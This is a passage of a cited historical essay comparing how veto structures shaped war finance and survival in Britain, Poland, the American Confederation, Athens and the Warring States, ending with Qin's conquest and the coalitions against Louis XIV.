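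Britain spent much of the money on its navy. Gennaioli and Voth cite Brewer's finding that even the smaller eighteenth-century warships cost more than the entire capital of the largest industrial companies. In 1780 Britain had about 79,000 soldiers and 109,000 men in its navy, while France had 183,000 and 85,000.

Brewer attributed the growth in revenue mainly to taxes on domestic goods, because the excise grew faster than customs. Dal Bó, Hutková and colleagues, in *Dissecting the Sinews of Power*, separated excise on imported goods from excise on domestic ones and found that taxes on traded goods supplied over half of indirect tax revenue around 1800. The navy therefore protected much of the trade that paid for it, an advantage a landlocked state could not have copied by changing its constitution.

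### Where Britain differed from Poland

As in Poland, three parties had to approve a law in Britain: the king, the Lords and the Commons. But both British houses decided by majority, so no single member had a liberum veto. After 1707 the Commons had 558 members, and defeating a popular bill in a full house took hundreds of votes. Once a bill received royal assent, it remained law whatever happened later in the session.

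Parliament also had much more time than the Sejm, which normally had six weeks. From 1689 Parliament met every year, for an average of 112 days, according to research cited in Pincus and Robinson's *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?* A British government that lost a vote in one session could try again within the year. Parliament's consent also covered the whole country, so ministers did not have to negotiate with each county, as the Dutch did with their provinces.

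Ministers ran the wars from day to day. After 1693 they controlled the committees that drafted the tax bills, and from 1706 only they could propose new spending. Cox explains that Parliament kept ministers under control through its power to force out any whose advice it disliked, since a successor could carry on the war. A threat to cut off money with troops in the field was not very believable, because doing so might lose the war.

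The crown still bribed members of the Commons, giving them offices and pensions to win their votes. The Act of Settlement of 1701 would have barred recipients from sitting, but later laws let many of them stay if they won re-election. This practice was corrupt and weakened a check on the king, but it also helped governments pass budgets. By contrast, the foreign courts that paid Polish deputies mostly wanted to stop legislation from passing.

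The most damaging foreign payments in England had gone to a king, Charles II. In 1670 he signed the secret Treaty of Dover with Louis XIV, who promised him money, and in 1672 the two attacked the Dutch together. Cox sees the treaty and the 1672 stop on debt payments as parts of a plan to escape Parliament's financial control. Charles's case suggests that a king who resents his parliament may accept foreign money to escape its control, although Hamilton thought a hereditary monarch had too much at stake to sell his country's interests.

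### Interest rates fell late

Lenders were slow to trust the British government under its new constitution of 1689. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades. Britain paid no less to borrow than European countries with weaker protection for property. Its rates also moved with those in Holland, which suggests investors were often reacting to events outside Britain.

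The early comparison with France is a particular problem for North and Weingast's argument. Cox quotes figures from the historian Stephan Epstein for the early 1690s, when the two countries were at war. England was paying 10% on short-term loans, while France could borrow long-term at 5%.

Pincus and Robinson reply that interest rates are the wrong thing to measure. A high rate gives an untrustworthy king one more reason to default, so a careful lender limits the loan instead of raising the rate. If lenders were rationing credit before 1688, greater trust should show up mainly as bigger loans. The government had no long-term debt until 1693, but by 1715 it had £29.6 million. The rate on long-term loans also fell, from 13.5% in 1694 to 8.5% in 1699, although this was still more than the best borrowers paid.

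War also increased the demand for loans, but it does not explain the whole change. Parliament authorized loans worth only about 5% of royal income a year under Charles II, including the years when he was fighting the Dutch. In 1699 and 1700, when England was at peace, the figure was 46%.

This reply is convincing about England before and after 1688, but it does not explain why France could borrow at 5%. Cox answers that many continental monarchs had broken their parliaments and could raise taxes to pay their debts without asking anyone. The Stuart kings could neither tax alone nor persuade Parliament to trust them, so lenders had no good source of repayment. England seems to have been weakest while the king and Parliament fought over control of taxation, and a victory by either side might have improved the country's credit.

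France's advantage did not last. Its government defaulted on part of its debts several times in the eighteenth century, including in 1759, during a war with Britain. In 1788 it ran out of credit and had to summon the Estates General, the national assembly that had last met in 1614.

### Who held the vetoes

Most members of Parliament were landowners, and a land tax helped pay the interest on the debt, so many of them could have gained from a default. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, therefore argues that adding veto holders is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a government trustworthy, and that lenders need allies among the veto holders.

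In England the financiers' allies were the Whigs, one of the two main parties. Financiers made up only 10 to 15% of the Commons, but they belonged to a Whig coalition that also agreed on religion, the royal succession and war with France. Whig landowners voted to service the debt partly to keep the financiers' support on those other issues. The Tories disliked the debt, the land tax and the Bank of England.

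Investors reacted to changes in party control even though the constitution stayed the same. The Tories took over the ministry in 1710 and won a landslide that October. Bank of England shares fell by 20% between July and early November, and the government had to pay more for long-term loans. In 1711 it made holders of short-term navy debt exchange it for shares in the new South Sea Company. Rates fell again after the Whigs returned to power in 1715, though the war had also ended by then. Stasavage estimates that full Whig control lowered rates by about two percentage points compared with full Tory control. The estimate is rough because he had data on few loans, but the fall in the Bank's shares is hard to explain without the change in party control.

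In France, by contrast, one proposal in 1715 would have given a representative assembly more power so that it could repudiate the royal debt. Lenders would have had little support in such an assembly, so another check on the king would have made their money less safe. *What we can learn from the early history of sovereign debt* (2015) reviews seven centuries of European evidence and also concludes that it matters a great deal who controls institutions and what they want.

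Schultz and Weingast (2003) argue in *The Democratic Advantage* that democratic institutions give states more financial power in long rivalries because lenders can punish leaders who default. But the political scientist Nikhil Kalyanpur describes research by Sebastian Saiegh on modern developing countries, where democracies were more likely than autocracies to reschedule their debts and paid similar interest rates. The advantage probably depends on lenders who live in the country and have political influence there, which limits how far the British example applies elsewhere.

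### Old rules and old tax offices

Pincus and Robinson also question how much the settlement of 1689 changed on paper. It said only that parliaments should meet "frequently", which was weaker than a medieval law requiring one every year. Parliament had audited royal spending before, in the 1620s, 1640s and 1660s. Pincus and Robinson think power shifted to Parliament in practice, and that the Whigs, whose strength came partly from growing trade, then used that power. Cox replies that the rule against collecting taxes for longer than Parliament had granted them was new, and that short grants forced the king to keep calling Parliament.

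The tax offices also predated the settlement, with the Board of Customs dating from 1671 and the Board of Excise from 1683. *State Capacity and Long-Run Performance* (Dincecco and Katz 2012) traces England's unusually uniform tax system to the Norman Conquest of 1066. Good administration was clearly necessary for what happened after 1688, but the Stuarts already had most of it, and their revenue stayed flat until Parliament was willing to vote more.

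Dincecco and Katz raise a more serious problem for the comparison with France. They argue that "absolutist" kings had firm control over spending but weak control over taxation, because provinces and privileged groups defended their old tax rights. The French king could go to war without asking anyone, but he had to bargain with many local elites for money, and France had no uniform national tax system until after 1789. Britain's victories therefore show that a state with a few well-organized vetoes can beat a state with many scattered ones. They are weaker evidence about how Britain would have done against a rival of the same size whose ruler could tax as he liked.

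### The protection of the sea

The sea also gave Parliament time to debate, because no army could march into Britain as armies did into Poland and the Dutch Republic. It probably helped Parliament survive too, since an island could rely more on a navy, which is much less useful than an army for suppressing a parliament. North and Weingast say that the king's opponents would probably have lost in the 1640s if he had had a standing army like those of the kings of France and Spain.

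The sea was only a partial defence. William had crossed it with an army in 1688, and Britain had to pay for a fleet every year to keep others from doing the same. Still, the sea helps explain why the new system had time to develop. The government needed about forty years after the settlement to bring its borrowing costs down to 3%, while the Polish reformers of 1791 had less than two years. Geography cannot explain why tax receipts tripled between 1685 and 1700, because England was also an island under the Stuarts.

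## The American Confederation and the argument for a fast executive

The Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781, joined the thirteen American states in a league whose Congress could declare war but could not tax. Congress was soon short of money, and in 1787 a convention in Philadelphia proposed a new constitution. During the campaign to ratify it, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 85 essays as *The Federalist*. *The Federalist* used Poland, the Holy Roman Empire and the Dutch Republic as warnings against vetoes, and in it Hamilton argued that a republic could safely have a fast, powerful executive.

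### Nine states or thirteen

Under the Articles of Confederation, each state had one vote in Congress. Nine states had to agree before Congress could go to war, make a treaty, borrow or spend money, set the size of the army or appoint its commander. Most other questions needed seven. Amendments to the Articles needed approval from Congress and then from all thirteen state legislatures.

The Confederation had no separate executive. Teaching American History's *Articles of Confederation* traces this to the colonists' experience of royal governors. Congress chose one of its members to preside, and no one could hold the post for more than one year in three. A committee with a delegate from each state could sit while Congress was in recess, but it could not use any power that required nine votes.

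The nine-state rule was stricter in practice than it looks, because a measure needed nine votes however many states attended. Five states could block a measure when all thirteen were present, two when ten were present, and one when only nine were. A state also lost its vote if only one of its delegates attended. Hamilton complained that poor attendance had often put Congress in the position of a Polish Diet, and that a state with about a sixtieth of the Union's people had several times stopped all its business.

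The unanimity requirement had already delayed the Articles themselves. Congress sent them to the states in November 1777, but Maryland refused to ratify until other states met its demands over the western lands they claimed. Maryland gave way in early 1781, in the sixth year of the war, partly because the enemy was citing the delay as a sign that the Union would break up.

### Asking the states for money

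Congress paid for the war partly by printing money, until the paper lost so much value that Congress gave it up in 1780. After that it depended on requisitions, demands on each state for a share of the common expenses. For example, it asked for $2 million for 1783, in four quarterly payments, according to a resolution in DocSouth, a digital archive of documents from the American South. The Articles obliged the state legislatures to levy the taxes, but Congress could not force them to.

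In 1781 and 1782 the states paid roughly half of what Congress asked, according to the magazine *Financial History* (2017). Payment then got worse. In 1785 Congress asked for $3 million, four times the previous year's figure, and according to Macmillan's textbook account, the legislatures of New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the demand. The requisition of 1786 brought in no money from any state, according to the law professor Calvin Johnson in *Impost Begat Convention*. The estates of the Holy Roman Empire, by comparison, had paid 72.5% of their dues for the Turkish wars, though the emperor, like Congress, could hardly force them to pay.

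Dougherty and Cain (1997), in *Marginal cost sharing and the Articles of Confederation*, explain the shortfall as a public goods problem, in which everyone benefits from a common defence whether or not they paid for it. A rough calculation shows how weak the incentive to pay was. In 1783 Congress proposed that Virginia, the largest contributor, pay about 17% of a common fund. If Virginia also received 17% of the benefit, each dollar it paid bought 17 cents' worth of defence for Virginians. Rhode Island's share was about 2%, so it got 2 cents. Holland paid 57% of the Dutch budget and would have got 57 cents, which helps explain why the Dutch quotas worked better. The calculation ignores the chance that one state's refusal would lead others to stop paying, which could have been a reason to pay. But expecting others not to pay seems to have made states less willing to pay themselves. *Collective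 Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (Dougherty, 2009) quotes Edmund Randolph of Virginia, who said every state used the others' probable failure to pay as its own excuse.

The states were short of cash, but poverty does not fully explain their failure to pay. In 1786 indebted farmers in Massachusetts took up arms against the courts in Shays' Rebellion. Cain and Dougherty (1999), in *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*, find that the states failed to fund a national army against it even though they had the resources, a common interest in order and an obligation to pay. Massachusetts put down the rebellion with troops that private donors had helped to finance.

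Congress had similar trouble raising soldiers. The states competed for recruits, and Hamilton called the result an auction, with men delaying enlistment because they expected the bounty to rise. By his account, states near the fighting strained beyond their means to fill their quotas, while most of the distant ones made little effort. The German estates had likewise paid more when they lay closer to the Ottoman frontier.

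*The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation? It Just Ain't So!*, a reply in *Economic Affairs* to the standard view, argues that Congress's difficulty in raising money was a benefit of the system. The states could indeed refuse to fund things they did not want. But Congress had already spent the money on the war and owed much of it abroad, so by the 1780s refusing to pay no longer prevented the expense.

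### Two import duties, two vetoes

In February 1781 Congress asked the states for the power to collect its own tax, a 5% duty on imports known as the impost. To make the request easier to accept, it dropped a clause that let Congress appoint the collectors, according to *Grant of Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024) from CSAC, a research centre on the Constitution at the University of Wisconsin. The impost would change the Articles, so every state had to agree.

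Twelve states approved the duty, but in November 1782 the lower house of the last one, Rhode Island, rejected it unanimously. CSAC's *R.I. Essay* (2023) gives several reasons. Rhode Island hoped to recover by reviving its overseas trade, some of its people feared a Congress that no longer needed the states, and others did not want to pay the full value of war debts that speculators had bought cheaply. The pamphleteer Thomas Paine tried to persuade the state in *Six Letters to Rhode Island*, but failed. Rhode Island's refusal also gave Virginia, a larger state, the chance to reconsider, and Virginia withdrew its consent.

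Congress tried again in April 1783 with a plan that made several concessions (printed in full in CSAC's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties*, 2024). The import duty would expire after 25 years, and the money could go only towards the war debt. The states would appoint the collectors, though Congress could dismiss them. The plan still required the consent of every state.

This time New York stopped it. Johnson points out that New York had accepted the 1781 duty while the British army occupied its harbour and it had no imports to tax. After the British left, the state set up its own duty, which supplied between a third and more than half of its revenue. People in New Jersey and Connecticut paid much of that when they bought goods that had come through the port. New York officially agreed to the 1783 plan, but it insisted on collecting the duty through its own officials and courts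 and on paying Congress in New York paper money, which Congress's most urgent creditors, who were Dutch, would not take. A committee of Congress decided that the conditions amounted to non-compliance, and the plan failed.

New York's veto shows more clearly than Rhode Island's why single vetoes are hard to remove. Rhode Island had mixed motives, some of them principled, but New York profited every year that the default outcome continued. Foreign governments did not have to bribe it, but they benefited too. Hamilton observed that they could trade freely with the Americans without offering anything in return, and that a British minister had recommended keeping temporary trade rules until it was clear whether the American government would "acquire greater consistency".

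The convention of 1787 got around the single-state veto by breaking the Articles' rule that all thirteen states had to approve any change. Its constitution would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had approved it. Madison defended this in *The Federalist 40* (1788), calling it absurd to leave the fate of twelve states to the perversity or corruption of a thirteenth. A state could still refuse, but it would be left outside the Union while the others went ahead.

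That changed the bargaining. More than 70% of the delegates to New York's ratifying convention had been elected as opponents, but by the time they voted, the Constitution was already in force without them. If New York City broke away to join the Union, Albany would become a small inland country paying duty to the city on its imports. The convention ratified the Constitution, and North Carolina joined in 1789 and Rhode Island in 1790.

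Johnson thinks the Articles would have survived with minor changes if either import duty had passed. He acknowledges that this is speculation, but it fits the order of events. The Americans also had advantages the Poles lacked in 1791. An ocean separated them from the strongest European armies, and no neighbour had made itself the guarantor of their old constitution.

### The European cases in *The Federalist*

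*The Federalist* presented the European confederations as failures. In *The Federalist 19* (1787), Madison and Hamilton called the Holy Roman Empire a "nerveless body" because its laws were addressed to rulers with their own armies, not to individuals. They claimed that enemies were in the field before the Diet had made its arrangements, and were retiring to winter quarters before the Empire's troops were ready. As an example of enforcement, they cited Donauwörth, a free city that the Empire outlawed after residents attacked an abbot. The duke of Bavaria marched in to carry out the sentence and kept the city for himself.

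Federalist No. 19 gives Poland only one short paragraph, which calls it unfit for either self-government or self-defence and notes that its neighbours had recently taken a third of its people and territory.

*The Federalist 20* (1787), also by Madison and Hamilton, found "imbecility in the government" of the Dutch Republic, along with foreign interference and quarrels between provinces. Its most interesting argument is that rules that are too strict force leaders to break them in emergencies. The States General, for example, exceeded its powers in 1648 when it made peace with Spain without Zeeland's consent. Once leaders are used to breaking a constitution for good reasons, they may go on to break it for bad ones. Madison and Hamilton thought tyranny had perhaps grown more often out of such emergencies than out of the full use of large legal powers.

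They also saw that Dutch methods would not work in America. Holland could advance money for a province that had not paid and collect it later, sometimes by armed force, because it was much stronger than the other provinces. Several American states were about equal in strength, so none could collect from the others this way.

In *The Federalist 75* (1788), Hamilton returned to the problem of counting absent members. The new Senate would have 26 members, and treaties would need the votes of two thirds of those present. Some critics wanted to require two thirds of all members, or 18. If only 18 senators attended, all of them would have to agree, while the convention's rule required 12. Hamilton wrote that a need for unanimity had produced "impotence, perplexity and disorder" wherever it prevailed, citing the Roman tribunes, the Polish Diet and the Dutch States General as examples.

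These essays were campaign literature, and later historians have found much wrong with them. The political scientist William Riker, in *Dutch and American Federalism* (1957), concluded that the American framers knew the Dutch system mostly at second hand and misunderstood much of it. *The Federalist 20* gives the date 1688 for a treaty that the States General signed "at the risk of their heads", which must be the alliance that Temple hurried through in 1668. Its larger mistake was to treat Dutch weakness in 1787 as typical. Under the same constitution the Dutch had been one of Europe's great powers, and they still paid more tax per head than the people of any rival.

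The account of the Holy Roman Empire in *The Federalist 19* has held up less well. Wilson and Whaley have shown that the Empire's courts settled many disputes and that hundreds of weak territories survived for centuries under its laws. *The Federalist 19* dismissed the Imperial Circles as small versions of the Empire with the same faults, although the Circles of Swabia and Franconia had kept troops in the field for decades. Bavaria's seizure of Donauwörth, which the essay also cites, was a real abuse, but it happened in 1607, before the Thirty Years War and the settlement that followed it.

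In December 1787, Madison and Hamilton correctly predicted that neighbouring powers would not allow a reform that made the Empire strong, even if the Germans agreed on it. Their critics tend to overlook this prediction. Less than five years later, Russia invaded Poland to undo a reform that strengthened the Polish state.

### The case for one executive

Even without the vetoes of single states, it was unsettled who should act once Congress had decided. In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Hamilton argued for giving all executive power to one person. He wanted the executive to have "energy", the ability to act decisively, quickly and secretly. He thought this required a single officeholder, a long enough term, secure pay and sufficient powers.

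Hamilton's first argument is that one person can usually decide faster than several and keep a secret better. He adds that people who share an office tend to become rivals, and often oppose a plan merely because somebody else thought of it. He accepts this in a legislature, where quarrels slow decisions but also encourage careful thought and restrain the majority, and where the opposition has to stop once a law passes. In an executive, disagreement can interfere at every step until the job is done, which could be disastrous in war.

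Rome was a difficult case for Hamilton because it had two consuls of equal power and still conquered most of the known world. He answered that the consuls usually came from the same class and had a common interest in defending its privileges. As Rome's territories grew, the consuls also divided the work, with one governing the city while the other commanded in the provinces, so having two of them caused less trouble.

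Hamilton's second argument is that when a council shares a decision, its members can blame each other and voters cannot tell whom to punish. New York's governor appointed officials together with a council, and after some scandalous appointments each side blamed the other. Hamilton therefore thought that a single executive would be easier to control as well as faster.

A small council might also be more dangerous than one man. Hamilton argued that dividing power protects the public only if it is shared among too many people to conspire. Six to twelve councillors could easily conspire, and together they would have more influence than any one of them alone. His example was the Decemvirs, ten Roman officials who were supposed to write laws and then refused to give up power. This is a serious objection to the assumption that adding a few more veto holders always makes a government safer.

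But Hamilton opposed letting the president make treaties without the Senate. In *The Federalist 75* he argued that a man who would return to private life after four years might sell his country's interests. The president would handle the talks, since secrecy and speed mattered in negotiation, and the senators would then decide whether to accept the treaty.

### Philip of Macedon and the Athenians

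Athenians had argued about the same advantages in the fourth century BC, when Philip II of Macedon was expanding towards them. Their citizen assembly debated every expedition. In his *First Philippic* (351 BC), the orator Demosthenes complained that the city held its festivals on time but its fleets had reached Methone, Pagasae and Potidaea too late to save those cities from Philip. He compared the Athenians to an untrained boxer who always moves his hands to wherever he was last hit.

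Two years later, in the *First Olynthiac*, Demosthenes described Philip as general, master and treasurer in one person, always present with his army. This gave Philip a great advantage in the speed and timing of war, but Demosthenes thought the same power made it harder for him to reach agreements. The people of Olynthus, which Philip was attacking, knew how he had treated those who betrayed other cities to him and could not trust his promises. Lenders distrusted English kings before 1688 for much the same reason.

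After Philip had won, Demosthenes reviewed the contest in *On the Crown* (330 BC). Philip, he said, had a standing army and plenty of money, and did not have to announce his plans in public decrees, defend himself in court or account to anyone. Demosthenes himself controlled nothing and had only the right to speak, which the assembly also gave to men in Philip's pay.

Demosthenes was defending his own record, so he had reason to stress the obstacles. Philip also had a larger territory, gold mines and a better army than Athens did. When the Athenians finally formed a strong alliance with Thebes, they still lost at Chaeronea in 338 BC. The speeches are good evidence that Athens lost several allies through delay, but not that a faster assembly would have defeated Philip.

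### Acting first and answering later

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that an executive should be able to act before the legislature can. Legislatures do not sit all the time and usually have too many members to act quickly, and legislators cannot foresee every emergency when they write laws. Locke therefore allowed the ruler a prerogative, a power to act for the public good without a law and sometimes against one. For example, an official may pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading.

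Locke warned that good princes had often been the most dangerous to liberty, because people let them do as they liked and worse successors then claimed the same powers as a right. If the ruler and the people disagreed about whether he had abused his prerogative, no judge on earth could decide, and the people could only "appeal to Heaven", by which Locke meant resistance.

The American constitution put several such judges in place. Making a law is slow because two houses and the president take part, but the president alone carries out the laws and commands the armed forces, which can be fast. Congress controls the money and may not fund the army for more than two years at a time. Voters can replace the president after four years, and the Senate can remove him earlier by a two-thirds vote if the House impeaches him. These checks therefore often come after a hasty decision. They work for mistakes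 that a country can survive, and only if the president is still weak enough to remove. Julius Caesar, whom the Romans made dictator for life, lost his position only when a group of senators killed him.

In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that the legal checks do much in an emergency. They argue that power shifts to the executive in a crisis, however the constitution divides it. Legislators and judges know less than the president and act later, and they do not want to be blamed if they obstruct him and something terrible happens. So they approve what he asks for, usually in broad terms. Posner and Vermeule's main cases are the attacks of September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. They believe that public opinion and elections still restrain presidents, and that a president who needs trust will often limit his own power,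 for instance by appointing members of the other party.

Dutch history supports part of this, since the provinces gave the House of Orange more power when France invaded in 1672 and 1747. But a state that shifts power only after an invasion suffers harm before it can act quickly. The 2008 case also fits the theory less neatly than it might seem, because Congress changed the terms of the Treasury's request without causing a fatal delay. The Treasury asked for $700 billion in a draft of about three pages. Congress wrote a much longer bill that released the money in stages. The House rejected it once, and a revised version became law thirteen days after the request.

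### Do unchecked states win more wars?

In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies won 76% of the time in wars between states from 1816 to the late 1980s, and other states 47%. They counted each participant separately and left out draws, which gave them 197 cases. If speed and secrecy usually decided wars, dictatorships should have won more often than democracies.

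| Type of government | Won after starting the war | Won as a target |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 14 of 15 (93%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Mixed regimes | 21 of 36 (58%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| Dictatorships | 21 of 35 (60%) | 16 of 47 (34%) |

Reiter and Stam offer two explanations for democratic victories. Elected leaders start wars mainly when they are likely to win, because they expect to lose office if they lose and because public debate exposes bad plans. Democracies' soldiers also fight with more initiative. Reiter and Stam found little support for the idea that democracies win by producing more weapons or attracting better allies. Others give more weight to money. David Lake, in *Powerful Pacifists* (1992), argued that democratic governments take less from their economies for private gain and so have more wealth for war, and Schultz and Weingast pointed to cheaper credit.

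If the first explanation is right, checks help by preventing foolish wars, which is less useful to a country that is attacked. The table fits this explanation, since democracies did considerably better in wars they started. But they also won more often than other states when they were the targets, so choosing wars carefully cannot be the only reason.

Michael Desch objected in *Democracy and Victory* (2002) that many of these wars were poor tests. Some democracies were far stronger than their opponents, and others won alongside dictatorships, as Britain and the United States did with the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Few good tests remained once he set such cases aside, and in his statistical analysis the type of government mattered much less than ordinary military power.

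Alexander Downes reclassified Reiter and Stam's cases in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009). He put back the draws they had left out and separated countries that joined a war later from those in it from the start. Democracies were then no longer significantly more likely to win. He also examined President Lyndon Johnson's decision to escalate the war in Vietnam in 1965. Johnson doubted that he could win quickly, but he feared that losing South Vietnam would wreck his domestic programme, so electoral pressure pushed him into a war he might otherwise have avoided. Reiter and Stam replied that their result survived when they handled draws and joiners in other ways.

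The 93% figure is fragile because it rests on only 15 cases. If three of the 14 victories had been defeats, the rate would be 73%, not far above the 60% for dictatorships. The sample also starts in 1816, after Poland-Lithuania, the Dutch Republic and the Holy Roman Empire had disappeared, and nearly all the democracies in it had majority voting and a government that could direct a war. It therefore provides little evidence about states with a liberum veto. It also cannot isolate the effect of speed, because a democracy may have a fast executive and a dictatorship may be badly run. The results still make it hard to believe that unchecked rulers have a large general advantage in war.

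More recent studies consider factors other than whether a state is a democracy or a dictatorship. *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (Benjamin Graham, Erik Gartzke and Christopher Fariss, 2017) attributes much of the democracies' record in war to the larger coalitions they fight in. *Dictators at War and Peace* (Jessica Weeks, 2014) compares autocracies where other members of the elite could punish the leader with those where they could not. Autocracies where civilian colleagues could remove the leader, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, chose their wars about as carefully as democracies and did about as well in them. Personal dictators such as Saddam Hussein started more conflicts and lost more often. Hussein needed no one's consent to invade Kuwait in 1990, and within seven months a coalition had driven his army out.

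## Qin and the failure of balancing among the Warring States

Between 230 and 221 BC, the kingdom of Qin conquered six independent states and founded the first Chinese empire. Unlike Austria and Prussia, which outgrew their fellow members inside a shared legal order, Qin and its rivals had no common court or assembly. The six could restrain Qin only by fighting it together. This is balancing, in which weaker powers join to stop the strongest from dominating them. A state that joins the strongest instead is bandwagoning.

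Many international relations theorists, most prominently Kenneth Waltz, have argued that balancing normally defeats any state that tries to dominate the rest. Balancing famously failed among the seven kingdoms known as the Warring States.

### Three centuries in which balancing worked

Qin lay in the far west, Chu in the south, Qi on the eastern coast and Yan in the northeast. Between them were Han, Wei and Zhao, formed when three clans divided the older state of Jin in 453 BC. All seven were monarchies, but they differed in how far each ruler could tax and recruit the peasants without relying on his nobles.

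For a long time the system behaved as Waltz would expect. Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) describes how one state after another sought domination and failed. A northern alliance under Qi checked Chu in 656 BC, and Jin checked Chu again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506, but Qin helped drive Wu out. When Wei attacked Zhao and then Han in the mid-fourth century, Qi intervened and beat Wei both times.

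Qin was one of the weaker powers for most of this period, and Wei had taken valuable land from it along the Yellow River. Qin started only 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BC, but 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221 BC.

### Shang Yang's reforms

The change began with Shang Yang, a minister from Wei whose reforms started in 356 BC. Qin borrowed much from Wei's earlier reforms, but Hui finds that Qin applied them more completely than anyone had before.

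The state registered households and governed them through a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages. Appointed officials replaced nobles in the administration. Every registered man received land, which encouraged him to produce more and helped the government find him when it wanted taxes or soldiers. By one estimate, taxes took nearly two thirds of what a household produced, though Hui notes that nobody has studied the total burden systematically.

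Qin conscripted all its men and also kept an elite professional force. Even a commoner could earn a higher rank, land and servants by fighting well. Soldiers who deserted or surrendered faced torture or death. Shang Yang, who created this system, was killed in 338 BC after his patron, the duke of Qin, died, but the next ruler kept the system.

The other states had also modernized by carrying out parts of the same programme. Qin's advantage was that fewer people could keep its ruler from getting the resources he wanted. Prussia's rise in Germany was similar in that respect, although Qin went much further.

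### How Qin broke the alliances

From the 330s BC, diplomats urged the weaker states to form a *hezong*, an alliance against Qin. Qin replied with *lianheng*, making deals with individual states to keep them from uniting. Zhang Yi, a Qin strategist, thought the alliances impractical because "even blood brothers fight over money".

His best-known success came in 312 BC, when the two strongest states, Chu and Qi, were allied. Qin offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if he would abandon Qi. The king did so, but Qin handed over only 6 *li*. Furious, he launched two badly planned attacks on Qin, and Qi, which he had just deserted, did not intervene. Chu lost both campaigns and ceded 600 *li* of its own territory.

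Qin also lied to enemy commanders. In 341 BC it invaded Wei, which Qi had just badly defeated. Qin's commander doubted that he could win a battle, so he invited his opponent to peace talks, took him prisoner and seized territory with little fighting.

Some of these stories may be exaggerated, since much of the surviving record comes from chroniclers who wrote under the next dynasty and had reason to blacken Qin. But Hui's count of wars does not depend on any single anecdote. Qin fought 51 wars of expansion and met only eight allied responses. It defeated or dissolved five of those alliances, and the three that beat it did not do enough damage to stop its rise. Over the same period, the six states attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars. The true number is probably higher, because the count leaves out wars between states that were no longer great powers.

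### From Changping to the empire

By 262 BC only Zhao still had an army that could face Qin alone. The two states fought over a border region for two years. Around Changping, the Zhao commander held his position and refused to risk a decisive battle. According to Hui, Qin bribed high officials at the Zhao court to have him dismissed. His replacement attacked in 260 BC and lost the army. According to ancient accounts, Qin killed 400,000 prisoners. Historians doubt the figure, but mass killing was Qin's policy because it kept a beaten state from recovering.

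Qin then besieged the Zhao capital, and Wei and Chu sent armies that broke the siege in 257 BC. By then Qin held about half the territory of the system. Ten years later an alliance led by a Wei general, the only alliance with a unified command, drove Qin's troops back to the Yellow River. Qin paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Hui thinks the outcome was still open until then.

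In 236 BC Qin switched from taking land piece by piece to conquering whole states. Its strategist Li Si argued that delay would give the other states time to recover and form another alliance. Qin paid large bribes alongside its military campaigns, and its remaining enemies fought alone. Han fell in 230 BC, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221.

The new dynasty lasted fifteen years. The First Emperor kept expanding on several frontiers, his subjects had to supply the soldiers, labour and taxes, and nobody in the government could make him stop. Rebellions broke out after he died, and the dynasty collapsed in 206 BC. The collapse is a fair warning about unchecked rule, but it did not restore the order that Qin had destroyed. Several conquered states reappeared during the rebellions and lasted only a few years before the Han dynasty reunited the country, using much of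 the administration that Qin had built.

### Why the six did not combine

The first difficulty for Qin's rivals was free-riding. Like the American states that did not pay Congress, each hoped to leave the common defence to the others. In 279 BC Qin was planning a massive invasion of Chu and asked Zhao for peace to avoid fighting on two fronts. Zhao agreed. Qin took the western half of Chu, and seventeen years later it attacked Zhao.

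Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, add that states farther from a conqueror are more tempted to free-ride, because they can leave the fighting to the conqueror's neighbours. Qi, which along with Yan was the farthest from Qin, largely withdrew from the contest after 284 BC and was the last state Qin conquered.

The six also recognized the danger late. In the 350s BC Qin could plausibly say that it only wanted its old place among the great powers, because it had been losing land for decades. For the next half century Qi looked at least as threatening. An alliance successfully balanced against Qi, crushing it in 284 BC, but this removed the main obstacle to Qin. Only then was Qin clearly the greatest threat, and by that time every other state except Zhao had suffered severe defeats, which made it harder to carry out reform just when they needed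 it most.

Finally, Qin's conquests made it stronger. It turned captured land into new prefectures, taxed and conscripted the people there, and used the territory as a base for the next campaign. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose seven states each begin with a strength of 1, and Qin gains the full strength of every state it absorbs:

| States absorbed | Qin | All the others together | Half of the others |
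|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |

If all the surviving states resist, they remain stronger than Qin until the third conquest. If only half of them resist, Qin is stronger after the second. But if conquest added nothing to Qin's strength, Qin would still have a strength of 1 after three conquests, and half of the survivors could outmatch it. Real states were not equal, and the victory of 247 BC shows that a well-led alliance could beat a larger enemy. The model still explains why delay was so dangerous, because each conquest strengthened Qin and removed a possible member of the next alliance.

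### Louis XIV and Napoleon

European coalitions had many of the same faults but did better. Louis XIV of France, like Qin, began by taking border territories piece by piece and paying other rulers not to interfere. From 1689 the Dutch, the English, the Holy Roman emperor and several smaller states fought him together for most of 24 years. Spain was on their side until 1697, but in the next war it fought alongside Louis, whose grandson had become its king. The allies were not especially loyal. Savoy made a separate peace in 1696, and Britain stopped fighting in 1712 while its allies fought on. The coalition still contained France, without having to defeat it completely. France kept much of what Louis had taken earlier, and his grandson kept the throne of Spain, but the peace barred a union of the two crowns.

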